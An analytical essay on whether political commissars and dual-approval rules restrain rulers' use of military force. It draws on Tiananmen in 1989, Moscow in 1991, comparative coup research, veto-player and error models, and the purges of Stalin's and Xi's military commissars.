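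Human Rights in China's introduction to the indictment also describes Xu as refusing to sign the deployment order. This is probably a mistake, since his superiors gave him the order orally. Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests and helped circulate the video, thinks the leadership summoned generals one at a time to stop them from sharing doubts, and points out that spoken orders left no paper trail. An approval rule that depends on signatures is easy to avoid if orders don't have to be written.

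At Deng's house on 17 May, Zhao accepted the decision as legitimate and did not try to veto it either, although he refused to enforce it himself. Torigian reports him as saying that a decision was better than none.

At his trial, Xu cited the one written party rule that might have protected him. A party document of February 1980, adopted after the Cultural Revolution, allowed officials to keep and express a dissenting view within the party but required them to carry out its decisions. It made an exception for extremely urgent cases in which doing so would immediately cause serious consequences. A massacre would seem to qualify, but the document left unclear who was to judge the consequences, and in Xu's case the judges were officers of the command he had defied.

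### A substitute rather than a second approver

Under the dual-head system, Wang was Xu's equal, so when Xu telephoned him in this crisis, Wang could receive the order and set the army moving. Nobody asked for Wang's consent. Wang recalled Xu saying that Wang and the others should decide who would command, while Xu recalled telling them to study how to carry out the order. In both versions, the officers of the 38th could discuss how to go to Beijing but not whether to go, as one would expect from the normal committee rules.

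If the 38th had needed approval from both Xu and Wang to leave its barracks, Xu's refusal would have stopped the order until the leadership persuaded or replaced him. The leadership did both within about a day, so even a true double approval might have delayed the army only briefly. Under the actual system, Xu's refusal caused no delay because Wang could start the preparations while others dealt with Xu.

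Requiring a second officer's approval makes an order easier to block, whereas letting that officer substitute for the first makes it easier to carry out, because the leadership needs only one of the two to cooperate. An organisation chart would look the same in both cases, with two leaders of equal standing at the head of the same unit.

Xu understood that the army could act without him, and his defence relied on this. He told the court that he had passed on the order and had not obstructed his unit. According to Torigian's summary, he also argued that the soldiers would have enforced martial law with or without him in command, because they served the party and not him. His lawyer called his conduct "passive non-execution" and contrasted it with holding back the troops or inciting them to rebel. The prosecutor replied that Xu had passed on the order only under pressure, and that a general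 who declines to command has failed in his duty. But nobody in the courtroom suggested that the operation had depended on Xu's consent.

The regional chiefs wanted the order to go through Xu. He recalled one of them saying that it would not be good to bypass the commander. They may have been thinking of morale, or of how it would look to the rest of the army. But if Xu had refused to make the call, they could have telephoned Wang themselves.

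The commissar was only part of the reason for this. Any army has deputies who can take over, and the 38th had a new commander by the time it fought its way into the city in June. The accounts cited here do not settle who led the column on 20 May. The commissar added speed and standing, because he was already in place and was the commander's equal. His superiors could also use him to put pressure on the commander. In the 38th, the political officers spent the evening of 18 May trying to talk a reluctant general into taking part.

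Xu's refusal probably did not have the effect he hoped for. Torigian told The New York Times that Xu seemed to believe his concerns might be passed upwards and slow the decision. Instead they alarmed the leadership. Jacobs and Buckley (2014), in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*, found that fear of splits in the military prompted party elders to mobilise between 180,000 and 250,000 troops. The 38th's officers had to assemble, condemn their former commander and pledge obedience. On the night of 3 June the 38th became notorious for shooting protesters and bystanders on its way to the square. A man who rode with it recalled that the soldiers first fired into the air and then, without orders, into the crowd. The 38th may have been harsher because it wanted to prove its loyalty, but frightened troops with bricks being thrown at them might have done the same without Xu's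 disgrace.

### The 28th Group Army at Muxidi

The 28th Group Army is the best contrary case, because its commander and commissar seem to have held back together. Most of what is known about it comes from Wu Renhua. In *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’* (2017), he explains that official publications left out the names of the units involved, so he identified them by comparing army propaganda, lists of awards and other documents. Wu is a careful researcher who openly takes a side.

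The 28th came from Datong, in Shanxi province. In May the crowds turned it back, as they did other units. It was ordered in again on 3 June, but it moved slowly, did not open fire and did not reach the square by its deadline of 5.30 the next morning.

By then other troops had already cleared the square. At about seven o'clock tens of thousands of residents stopped the 28th's convoy near Muxidi, a district to the west where soldiers had shot many people during the night. Wu describes what happened next in his day-by-day chronicle of 1989. The residents told the soldiers about the killings. The soldiers did not believe them, but began to waver when some residents fetched bloodstained clothes from a nearby hospital. The high command sent a helicopter with a loudspeaker to order the convoy to force its way through. The commander, He Yanran, and the political commissar, Zhang Mingchun, ignored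 the order, and eventually they and their men left their vehicles and walked away. The crowd burned 74 of the vehicles, including 31 armoured ones.

Wu writes that He and Zhang "took the lead" in passive disobedience, and the two men probably did stall together deliberately. They had a direct order to advance and hours in which to obey it. Their troops had weapons, and other units in the same position had fired. The leadership also seems to have blamed both men, since it demoted He after a court-martial and moved Zhang to a lesser post in Jilin province. Some of the evidence points instead to the army falling apart around them. A convoy stuck in a furious crowd has few options, and abandoning armoured vehicles to be burned looks more like a collapse than a plan. Wu does not record what the two men said to each other or which of them made up his mind first.

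The two leaders' agreement mattered more than their titles. In the 38th, one leader balked and the order went to the other. In the 28th, neither leader was willing to carry out the order when the helicopter came. Zhang did not need a veto, and there is no sign that he claimed one or that the party committee held a vote. He did not enforce the order, as a commissar was there to do. This fits Colton's and Li's view that political officers tend to side with their units. At Muxidi, that tendency may have kept an army from shooting its way through a crowd.

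Other officers and soldiers held back with less drama:

- Xu Feng, who commanded the 116th Division of the 39th Group Army, learned of the bloodshed and kept his troops in the eastern suburbs. One of his officers told Jacobs and Buckley that he pretended his radio had broken down while headquarters called for him again and again. The officer's account does not mention the division's commissar.
- Soldiers of the 64th Group Army met residents carrying the body of a nine-year-old boy. Wu writes that many of the soldiers were shocked and many units scattered. Students later handed in 41 guns that the 64th had left behind.
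- Paratroopers south of the square faced crowds all day on 4 June and, by Wu's account, kept firing into the air because they could see that the people were unarmed.

None of this saved the protests, because the leadership had brought in more units than it needed. This was substitution again, now with whole armies. According to Wu, Yang also feared that if even one squad mutinied, others would follow. The leadership therefore flew in the 12th Group Army to watch the other troops. It chose an army descended from the forces in which Deng had served as political commissar during the civil war.

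### Moscow in August 1991

Two years later Soviet leaders also sent tanks into their capital, and this time the operation failed. On 19 August 1991 a committee of senior officials announced that it had taken power. Its members included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. The committee had confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday residence in Crimea. Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic that June, went to the republic's parliament building, known as the White House, and called for resistance. Thousands of people gathered to protect the building.

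Some officers changed sides openly. Major Sergei Evdokimov, who was with a tank battalion near the White House, agreed on the first day to use his tanks to defend it. More officers delayed. The committee's plan to storm the building needed paratroopers, interior ministry troops and the KGB's Alpha commando unit. Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne forces, kept in touch with Yeltsin's side while appearing to follow orders. Alpha's officers were unwilling to lead an assault that would kill large numbers of civilians. Each force could see that the others were delaying, and the assault never took place. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles on the night of 20 August, and Yazov withdrew the troops the next day.

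These stories are not fully reliable, because once the coup had failed, every officer in Moscow had a reason to remember opposing it. But there is no doubt that the troops did not attack the White House, even though the committee wanted it and had enough troops to take it.

Political officers were still only deputies and had no veto, and the party they represented had given up its constitutional monopoly on power in 1990. The best-known refusals came from commanders and special forces officers. If political deputies tried to get waverers to obey, they failed. The party's political officers had little visible effect on whether the army obeyed or refused.

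The split among the leaders probably mattered much more. An officer who ignored the committee could say that he was obeying Yeltsin, an elected president, or that he was waiting for Gorbachev, the lawful commander-in-chief. He could also hope to be on the winning side by the end of the week. Xu had no such choice in 1989, because Zhao disagreed with Deng but issued no rival orders. Torigian argues that for party members of that generation, rejecting Deng would have meant rejecting the party. Seven retired generals signed a letter against using the army, and two retired marshals appealed for a peaceful solution, but none of them commanded troops.

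### Objecting and stalling

In both capitals, restraint came from people the leaders needed on the spot: a general and a commissar in a stranded convoy, a division commander who would not answer his radio, and commandos who did not want to go first. No one stopped the troops by withholding an approval that the rules required. Residents with no authority over anyone also blocked the roads on 20 May and held up the crackdown for two weeks, longer than any officer did.

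Defenders of approval rules could answer that the 1989 crackdown in Beijing didn't test one, because Deng didn't need Zhao's signature. If he had, he would have had to persuade Zhao or remove him before any unit moved, and the moderates were hoping for delay. This is the strongest reason not to conclude from 1989 that formal approval is useless. But it concerns a second signature at the top, from someone who disagreed with the ruler. Wang and Liu, the commissars who handled the order, did not have the power to delay it that a required signature would have given Zhao.

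The refusals also differed in timing. Xu Qinxian objected openly, through the proper channel, two days before his troops were due in Beijing, which gave his superiors time to bypass him. He Yanran, Zhang Mingchun and Xu Feng said little and stalled on the day they were meant to act, when their superiors would have had to locate them before replacing them.

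## What comparisons across countries show

Political scientists have compared many armies to try to separate the effects of political officers from those of wars and purges happening at the same time. They have learned the most about how these officers affect coups, less about how they affect fighting ability and the abuse of civilians, and very little about how they affect the use of force ordered by the ruler.

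### Fewer coup attempts

Matthews compared dictatorships between 1950 and 2010 to test whether those with political officers had fewer coup attempts, and whether political officers helped defeat the attempts that occurred. He defines political officers as those who watch and report, whether or not they can block an order, so his results cannot show whether requiring their countersignature has any additional effect.

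Matthews describes political officers as "coup detectors, but not coup resisters". He found strong evidence that they prevent coup attempts, but they were not especially effective at stopping an attempt once it was under way.

This is what one would expect from political officers spread across an army. Suppose a colonel needs ten units to seize the capital, and the political officer in each has a one in ten chance of noticing something odd. If they notice independently, the chance that all ten miss the plot is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%. If the colonel needs twenty units, the chance that all of them miss it falls to about 12%. Each unit he recruits strengthens the coup but also makes it more likely to be discovered. That risk may lead him to give up, or never to approach his colleagues at all, so political officers can prevent a coup without detecting anything.

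Once a coup begins, the same political officers can do little to stop it. Each is isolated in a unit that the plotters may already control, and he reports to his superiors rather than to other political officers, so they cannot assemble as a force. To defeat a coup in progress, a ruler needs armed troops outside the plot, such as a separate security force. Matthews describes such forces as better than political officers at resisting coups but worse at noticing them in advance. The *Storozhevoy* mutiny of 1975 fits this, since loyal pilots and sailors stopped the ship after its political deputy had seized it.

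The finding about coups under way may understate how useful political officers are at that stage, because plots that get past them are probably better hidden and better organised than the ones they catch. It is also hard to know how many plots they detected, because a plot that ends in a quiet arrest may never appear in a list of coup attempts.

### Is it the officers or the party?

Matthews uses Mozambique as an example. Its ruling party, Frelimo, survived a coup attempt in 1975, the year of independence, and introduced political officers in 1978. It then went more than forty years without another attempt, despite a long civil war, which usually makes coups more likely.

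But Frelimo had also fought a guerrilla war to win power. Levitsky and Way (2022) found that authoritarian regimes born of violent social revolution lasted much longer on average than others. They note that every communist regime that survived into this century began this way. The only Soviet clients in sub-Saharan Africa to survive the end of the Cold War were Angola and Mozambique, which had both come out of revolutions. A party that fights its way to power usually builds its own army, and its generals are often old comrades who would lose a great deal if the party fell. Such a party might face few coups even without political officers.

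Ruling parties can also prevent coups by handing out jobs and giving rivals an orderly way to share power. And a party needs many reliable members before it can put one in every unit. The Vietnamese Communists decided after 1945 that political officers should countersign military orders, but had too few of them to apply the rule consistently until the late 1940s. The presence of political officers may therefore partly be a sign of a strong party. Researchers can adjust for party strength, but it is hard to measure, and few regimes have had an extensive system of political officers without a strong party to run it.

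Soviet foreign policy offers a way to test this, because Moscow pressed its methods on other governments. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey, 2020) uses data on all dictatorships that had a great-power patron between 1946 and 2010. Soviet sponsorship was associated with a regime's survival, while American, French and British sponsorship was not. Casey attributes this to the coup prevention strategies that Moscow imposed, including party control of the army. In a 2024 Democracy Paradox interview, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*, he said that the West had thought it was strengthening its clients' armies, but that the political effects of stronger armies led to instability in the longer term.

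Casey's comparison makes it less likely that a ruler's existing strength explains everything, since some of the controls came from abroad. But the problem remains, because Moscow chose which governments to sponsor and preferred those with parties like its own. It is also hard to separate the effects of different controls. The Soviet army had political officers and was also watched by KGB departments, so if a client state copied both, we could not tell which one had prevented coups. Casey worked with Levitsky and Way on the statistical analysis of revolutionary regimes, so he would presumably accept that both explanations have some merit.

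Political officers probably reduce the number of coup attempts, and by more where a strong party backs them, because reporting a plot does little good unless someone at the top can act on the report. This makes them a fairly effective loyalty check against force aimed at the ruler, although how effective is uncertain. None of this evidence suggests that they need a veto to play this role.

### North Vietnam and the signature that faded

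The usual objection to commissars is that they make armies fight badly. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, points out that statistics are a poor way to test this, because low casualties can mean either that an army is skilled or that it surrendered. She instead studied two pairs of fairly evenly matched enemies: North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq.

Talmadge thinks that political interference in an army is almost universal and that its form matters more than its amount. In her account, leaders can promote officers for ability, make them train hard, let them decide on the battlefield and encourage them to share information. Or they can promote for loyalty alone, restrict training, split up command while keeping the big decisions for themselves, and stop officers from talking to one another. Her later book, *The Dictator's Army*, argues that rulers who face serious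 coup threats tend to choose the second set of practices and waste much of their military power as a result.

North Vietnam is the important case here because its army had close party control and political commissars, and also fought very well. The party placed loyal people throughout the army but usually put military skill first when choosing commanders. By the early 1960s, recruits got about three months of initial training, with only about two weeks spent on politics.

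The commissars' power over orders changed over time. During the war against France, the party had to promote many officers whose only qualification was military competence. In 1952 it therefore introduced a "two-commander system", which required political officers to sign off on all orders, down to platoon level, and caused considerable friction. Commanders and commissars were still competing for control in the early 1960s, but the commanders won as the war in the South escalated. Prisoners and defectors described either a commander who was plainly in charge or an uneasy division of labour in which the commissar kept out of combat decisions.

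The requirement for a political officer's signature faded in North Vietnam, much as it had in the Red Army, once the party had less reason to distrust its commanders. By the 1960s the leadership had little to fear from its generals, who were mostly senior party men. Võ Nguyên Giáp, the most famous of them, held six government, party and military posts at once. Talmadge calls coups "virtually a non-issue" for North Vietnam's leaders, and cites the historian William Turley's view that political officers mainly indoctrinated peasant recruits and found new party members.

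North Vietnam therefore shows that an army can fight well with commissars in it, but it is weaker evidence that an army can do so when they have a veto. The signing rule cannot have been crippling, since the Vietnamese beat the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, two years after it came in, but it is unclear how strictly anyone applied it during battle.

South Vietnam was about as rich and as populous as the North and had massive American aid, but most of its army fought poorly. Talmadge blames its leaders' choices about promotion, training and command. Her best evidence is the army's 1st Division, which belonged to the same country and faced the same enemy as the rest of the army, but which the leaders treated differently and which fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. In the Iran–Iraq war, both governments began with practices that damaged their armies. Iran had three times Iraq's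 population and Iraq had better weapons, but neither could use its advantage well, and most of the first six years were a bloody stalemate. In the early battles, Iranian regular units that had trained under the Shah showed more tactical skill than the revolutionary volunteers.

China's record also suggests that commissars do not determine how well an army fights. Talmadge rates the Chinese army's performance as excellent against the Americans in 1950 and the Indians in 1962, but poor against the Vietnamese in 1979. The army had commissars and party committees in all three wars.

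None of these comparisons separates the effect of commissars from the effects of other things rulers do to their armies. A binding countersignature splits command, which Talmadge counts among the harmful practices, and the friction in Vietnamese units makes it plausible that countersignatures did some damage. But an officer who teaches politics and stays out of operations probably does little harm beyond taking up some training time.

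Historians also have to separate the harm commissars did from the harm terror did. Stalin's purge removed experienced commanders, and would have done so whether or not commissars had to sign orders. Units that fired on retreating troops may have kept some soldiers in the line, but they did so through fear of death, not by having a second person approve the commander's plan. The Red Army experienced commissar control, the purge and these units within about five years. A historian who finds that it fought badly in 1941, or stubbornly in 1942, cannot attribute either to the commissars without first accounting for the other two.

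### North Korea

North Korea might be the best place to study the system in its most extreme form. In *Why Kim Jong Un has little reason to fear a Wagner-style rebellion*, Tertitskiy, a historian of the North Korean army, discusses the country's defences against a coup like the 2023 mutiny by Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. He argues that North Korea has systematically guarded against regime change, even when this made its military less effective.

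That judgement covers all of the regime's many controls. Hutchinson's study of the Korean People's Army lists the General Political Bureau, which runs the political officers, alongside a separate Military Security Command and the party's Organization and Guidance Department. If a plot failed, any of the three might have caught it. The army has also fought no major war at home since 1953, so researchers must largely infer how much the controls reduce its effectiveness.

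It is unclear whether a North Korean commander's orders need a political officer's signature, since none of the works cited here documents such a rule. Tertitskiy's description of the army as "forged in the Soviet image" is little help, because when North Korea founded its army in 1948, Soviet political officers had been deputies without a veto for more than five years. If North Korea does require a countersignature, it took the idea from an earlier Soviet period or from China, or devised it independently.

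### Violence that nobody ordered

Political officers also lecture soldiers, and the lectures may do more to protect civilians than any power the officers have over orders. In *The commander's dilemma*, Hoover Green (2016) argues that every commander needs fighters who will use violence without hesitating, but also needs to control whom they use it on and how. Rewards and punishments are not enough because, as she writes in her later book, fighters are often out of their superiors' sight while frightened, angry and under great stress. Commanders therefore do better if their fighters share their goals, and Hoover Green thinks political education is the institution most likely to achieve this.

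The political education has to be detailed. In a Drexel University interview, *The Commander's Dilemma* (2019), Amelia Hoover Green said it could not be "something vague like 'yay democracy'". Fighters have to understand what the war is for and believe in it.

Hoover Green focuses mainly on what she calls the repertoire of violence, meaning the kinds of violence an armed group uses and their proportions. A group that kills its opponents but does not rape, torture or loot has a narrow repertoire, even if it kills many people. She predicts that political education narrows the repertoire but does not necessarily reduce the number of deaths, particularly if commanders want people killed.

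She found what she calls preliminary support in a comparison of reported rape by rebel forces in different countries and in a closer study of the civil war in El Salvador. But in *Armed Group Institutions and Combatant Socialization* (2017) she found that the content and delivery of training varied a great deal within the Salvadoran groups as well as between them, so the existence of a political education programme in a group is weak evidence of what a particular fighter learned.

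Oppenheim, Vargas and Weintraub (2013), in *Learning How (Not) to Fire a Gun*, used a survey of 1,485 former fighters from Colombia's left-wing FARC guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries to estimate how much military and political training different parts of each group had received. They then compared these estimates with killings of civilians in each region. More political training was associated with fewer killings, even after they accounted for military training and how heavily the groups punished their fighters. Military training without political training appeared to be associated with more killings, perhaps because it made fighters better at killing without changing whom they wanted to kill.

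Some respondents had been political officers. They described organising local people, settling disputes, teaching ideology and making sure troops treated civilians properly. Their work was close to a commissar's, except that they did not sign the commander's orders.

The Colombian result is a correlation, and units with good political training may also have had better leaders. A similar problem arises in Sierra Leone. Freiberg's *From Books to Bullets* reports that the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel group, taught politics often until 1996, and that reports of sexual violence by its members rose as the teaching declined afterwards. But the teaching declined because the rebels were increasingly working with renegade soldiers, who could have caused the rise.

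The content of political training also matters. Oppenheim and colleagues expect it to increase killings where a group's ideology is hostile to civilians, citing the Hutu extremists of the Rwandan genocide. Soviet soldiers had been exposed to years of wartime propaganda encouraging hatred of Germans, and in 1945 they raped very large numbers of women in Germany even though their units had political deputies. NextShark's *North Korean troops in Ukraine ordered to die before capture* relays a report by the Seoul-based outlet Daily NK that North Korean political officers there hold sessions twice a week, telling soldiers to kill themselves with grenades to avoid capture. The report is second-hand, but if it is right, political education can align soldiers with their ruler even when that means their own deaths.

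So political officers can plausibly reduce looting, rape and killing that the leadership does not want, if they teach restraint and the leadership means it. But most of the evidence comes from rebel groups, and Freiberg says that researchers have lacked comparable data across countries even for those. She has been collecting such data for African rebel groups between 1989 and 2021. About half of them held compulsory classes, while 93% relied at least partly on speeches by their leaders. Nobody cited here has measured whether state armies with political officers abuse civilians less than those without. Li argues that commissars help their units hide failures, which gives reason to doubt any figures that such armies report about themselves.

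### Force that the ruler orders

There is no comparable study of whether political officers stop a ruler from using force, and one would be difficult to do. Governments rarely publish the orders they give in a crackdown, and even more rarely those they dropped because an officer objected. Refusals may also look like something else, such as a broken radio or a traffic jam.

In research on coups, Matthews notes that soldiers and officers often resent having to repress their own people, which gives a ruler a reason not to use the army against them. Political officers may weaken this restraint by warning him of the resentment in time, but nobody has shown that they do.

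Researchers could start with crackdowns, which are harder to hide than the orders behind them. They could record which armies had political officers and which units obeyed, though strong parties would complicate this comparison too. A few cases already suggest that the answer will not be simple. Romania's army, for example, had political officers in December 1989, and within a week it fired on protesters and then changed sides.

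## Why it matters who appoints the second approver

No study has measured whether political officers hold back force that a ruler wants to use, but simple models can show what effect a second approver should have. In these models, who signs matters more than the rule requiring a signature. A ruler who chooses the signer can require a second signature on every order without giving up any control.

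### The absorption rule

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for people or bodies who must agree to a change before it can happen. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows that adding a veto player often does not make change harder, because a player whose preferences add no new objection has no effect. Tsebelis says that the existing veto players have "absorbed" the new one.

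Suppose the level of force is measured from 0 to 10, where 0 is the present state of no force, and each person accepts any level closer to his ideal than 0 is. A commander whose ideal is 3 would accept 5, because 5 is two steps from his ideal and 0 is three. He would refuse 7, which is four steps away. His limit is 6, which is as far from his ideal as 0 is. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, works out limits in the same way for presidents who can veto laws.

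The ruler now also requires a commissar's signature, and appoints a loyal man whose ideal is 8. For the commissar, 0 is the worst level on the scale, so he signs anything the commander would sign, and the limit stays at 6. An independent approver with an ideal of 2 would accept only levels below 4, so the limit would fall to 4.

| Who must sign | Levels that all signers accept | What a ruler who wants 8 can get | What a commander who wants 3 can get |
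|---|---|---|---|
| Commander alone | Below 6 | Just under 6 | 3 |
| Commander and loyal commissar (ideal 8) | Below 6 | Just under 6 | 3 |
| Commander and independent approver (ideal 2) | Below 4 | Just under 4 | 3 |

The independent approver makes no difference to a commander who follows his own wishes, since both of them accept 3. To hold that commander back, the approver would need an ideal below 1.5. An approver with an ideal of 2 matters only when the orders are written by someone who wants more force than the commander does. Tsebelis calls the person who makes the proposal the agenda setter and finds that he has a large advantage, because he can pick the acceptable outcome he likes best.

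An agenda setter who knows what everyone will accept has no reason to propose something that will fail. In Miller's model, a legislature that can foresee a veto writes a bill the president will sign, so the veto affects the law even though the president never uses it. The lack of a documented case of a Red Army commissar refusing to sign is therefore weak evidence that the commissars' signatures had no effect.

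The commissar in this example is redundant only when the starting point is no higher than 3, the commander's ideal. Tsebelis's rule covers added veto holders whose ideals lie among those of the existing ones. If the commander (3) and the ruler (8) both had vetoes, a commissar anywhere between them would be redundant from any starting point. People prefer a proposal to the starting point when their ideals are on the proposal's side of the halfway point between the two. If the commander and the ruler are both on that side, anyone between them is too.

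A commissar at 8 who joins a commander at 3 is outside that range and can block some changes. Suppose the army is already fighting at level 7. The commander wants to reduce the fighting to 3, but the commissar thinks even 7 is slightly too low, so he refuses every reduction. A loyal second approver therefore doesn't make it harder to start an attack but can make it harder to end one. The Red Army of 1941 had a similar problem, since a commissar who agreed to a retreat risked being shot along with the commander.

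The French president can refuse to sign government ordinances, but this power makes no difference when he and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp. In 1986 François Mitterrand, a Socialist, had to work with a right-wing government, and he refused to sign its ordinances. The rule had not changed, but the government had not chosen Mitterrand and could not dismiss him. It got around his refusal by passing the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

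In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) compares institutions to shells, because what they produce depends on who occupies them. He warns that simply counting vetoes can mislead, and notes a similar point by James Madison, who thought the two chambers of the US Congress were less likely to combine for a bad purpose the more they differed. By that standard, a commander and a commissar who owe their posts to the same party leader are a poor check on each other.

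### Approvers who make the same mistakes

So far each person has known exactly what he was approving. If officers sometimes misjudge an order, a second approver might be useful even when both want the same thing. He could notice that the map is out of date, or that the "enemy column" is a line of refugees.

Suppose two approvers each wrongly approve 10% of bad orders. If they judge independently, the first would let through 100 of every 1,000 bad orders and the second would stop 90 of those, so only 1% would get both approvals.

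Now suppose that the second approver copies the first nine times in ten and judges independently the rest of the time. When the first wrongly approves an order, the second approves it too with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 91%. The second therefore stops only nine of every 100 bad orders that the first approves, and both approve 9.1% of all bad orders.

An inspector would have trouble spotting this from the second approver's record. The second approver still approves 10% of bad orders, the same as if he judged every order himself. The inspector would have to compare the two officers' mistakes to see that they nearly always make the same ones.

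A second approver may think hard about an attack and still reach the same answer as the commander. This tends to happen when he depends on the commander for information or knows that their common superior wants the attack. Civil War commissars read the same dispatches as their commanders, so a false report could mislead both. Who appoints them also matters, because a ruler who selects both officers for the same qualities will probably choose people with the same blind spots.

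A second approver who judges independently rejects more good orders than one who copies the first. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compare organisations in which two people must both approve a project with organisations in which either can approve it alone. Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. If each approver also wrongly rejects 10% of good orders, two independent approvers reject 19% of them, compared with 10.9% when the second is the copying approver. An army that wants its second approver to catch mistakes has to accept more delay and more wrong refusals, which were part of what commanders complained about when they complained about commissars.

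### Needing both officers or either one

Sah and Stiglitz's comparison also applies to disobedience. Suppose a ruler gives an order that many officers would hate to carry out, and each of two officers independently has a 20% chance of refusing it. With a single officer in charge, the order fails 20% of the time.

If both officers must agree, the order goes ahead only when neither refuses, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so it fails 36% of the time. If either can carry it out alone, it fails only when both refuse, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Adding the same second officer can almost double the ruler's 20% risk of failure or cut it to a fifth. The replacement of Xu Qinxian in 1989 worked the second way, because his commissar could set the army moving without him. A third officer who could also carry out the order alone would cut the risk to 0.8%.

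These figures change if the two officers influence each other. If the second copies the first nine times in ten, an order that needs both officers fails 21.6% of the time, and an order that needs either one fails 18.4% of the time, so the second officer hardly affects the outcome under either rule. At Muxidi, the commander and commissar of the 28th Group Army held back together, so having two leaders did not help the high command.

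A ruler who wants a substitute should therefore prefer a commissar who keeps some distance from the commander. But Colton and Li found that political officers tend to side with their units, which is a reason to doubt that real commissars reduce the risk of refusal by nearly as much as the 4% implies.

### Fear of punishment and other omissions

Tsebelis deliberately leaves out cases in which somebody rewards a veto holder for agreeing. He accepts that this happens, but allowing for it in the model would make almost any outcome possible and so rule out systematic analysis. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, treats the absence of such side payments as one of the theory's very strong assumptions. It may be reasonable for parties in a coalition government, but it is a poor assumption for an army whose ruler can promote or execute an approver.

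Suppose officers fear refusing an order as much as they would dislike an outcome four steps further from their ideal on the scale of force. Everyone's limit then rises by four. The commander, who would have refused at 6, now accepts anything below 10. The independent approver, who would have refused at 4, now accepts anything below 8. Together they allow anything below 8, which is more force than the commander alone would have allowed without fear, even though the approver wants very little.

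Fear also weakens a rule that both officers must agree. If it reduced each officer's chance of refusing from 20% to 5%, two officers deciding independently would block slightly less than 10% of orders, while a single officer who was not afraid would block 20%. Frightened officers are also less likely to decide independently, because the second to sign knows that refusing will make him conspicuous.

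The models also leave out several things that mattered in the historical cases. They don't include approvers who change someone's mind, as Arkhipov probably did on the submarine B-59, or orders given by telephone because a signature would be inconvenient. They rank all uses of force on a single scale, although an approver might accept a large attack on soldiers and refuse a small one on a village. They also ignore time, but a refusal that delays an attack by two days may matter a lot even if the ruler then replaces the person who refused.

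Their results also depend on knowing what people want, and Ganghof thinks many studies of vetoes go wrong here. Researchers usually infer preferences from behaviour and then use those preferences to explain the same behaviour. A commissar who signed everything might have had an ideal of 8, or he might have had an ideal of 2 and feared for his family in Moscow. The signatures in the archive would look the same in either case. A commissar's obedience therefore doesn't reliably show that he agreed with his rulers, though whether he agreed made little difference to the people affected by what he signed.

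### Stalin's senior commissars

This matters for commissars only if the ruler who wanted force used also controlled who held the approvers' posts. By 1937 Stalin could certainly remove the people in them. The commissars who returned that May belonged to an organisation under Yan Gamarnik, who had run the Red Army's political administration since 1929. On 31 May, three weeks after the decision to restore the commissars, Gamarnik shot himself at home after learning that the leadership had dismissed him. The political police arrested his deputy, Anton Bulin, in November, and Bulin was executed by firing squad the following year.

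Gamarnik's successor, Pyotr Smirnov, ran the political administration until December 1937, when he took charge of the navy. The police arrested him six months later, and a court sentenced him to death in 1939. Lev Mekhlis, who had been Stalin's secretary and the editor of *Pravda*, replaced him at the political administration and later served at Kerch.

At the top of the army, the purge hit the party's representatives at least as hard as the commanders they were supposed to watch. By a commonly quoted count, it removed all 16 army commissars, who held the highest political rank in use at the time. At corps level, it removed 25 of 28 commissars and 50 of 57 commanders, close to 90% of each group. Other counts differ by a few names, and some of the men removed survived prison and came back. Officers lower down were much safer.

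Stalin personally approved lists of people to be shot, and nobody in the political administration could protect its leaders from him. Some arrests began instead with policemen who had targets to meet or frightened officers who denounced one another. The commissars regained their authority over orders in the same months that they lost any security in their posts. A commissar in 1938 had more power to refuse a commander than in 1936, but he also had much more reason to fear refusing Stalin.

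### Xi Jinping and the Central Military Commission

Xi has tightened his control over PLA posts by less violent means. The PLA's reserve units used to answer both to the army and to local party committees, and local party secretaries commonly served as their first political commissars. On 1 July 2020, the party's central leadership and the Central Military Commission (CMC) took sole command of the reserves, removing local party officials from reserve command.

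The change probably made no difference to ordinary orders, because the local secretaries were party officials who owed their careers to the leadership. The secretaries would have mattered most if the leadership had split, as it did in 1989, and a provincial secretary had sympathised with the losing side. Provincial secretaries still hold party posts in the provincial military districts, but those districts mainly handle recruitment and mobilisation.

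The CMC also works differently from the party committees below it. In a brigade's committee, the commander and the commissar each have one vote and must accept the result. But China's constitution gives the CMC's chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work, and in 2017 the party added this "chairman responsibility system" to its charter. According to official explanations, the chairman commands all the armed forces and makes the final decision on every major question of defence. The other members can advise him but cannot outvote him, so the commission has only one veto player, in Tsebelis's terms.

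Xi nevertheless removed almost all of the others. The commission had seven members when the party appointed it in October 2022:

| Member | Main post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Investigation announced in January 2026; expulsion in September |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expulsion in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Dismissal in October 2023; later a suspended death sentence for graft |
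| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Investigation announced in January 2026; expulsion in September |
| Miao Hua | Head of the Political Work Department | Suspension in November 2024; expulsion in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

The purge had become visible in July 2023, when the leadership replaced both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles. It gave the command to Wang Houbin, an outsider from the navy. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including Wang.

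Miao Hua was another of the nine, and his fall is the most relevant to commissars. He headed the Political Work Department, which runs the PLA's political officers and has a large part in deciding whom the army promotes. Four of the nine were political officers: Miao, his deputy He Hongjun, and the political commissars of the ground forces and the navy. They were supposed to check everyone else's loyalty, and the party claimed that they were disloyal themselves.

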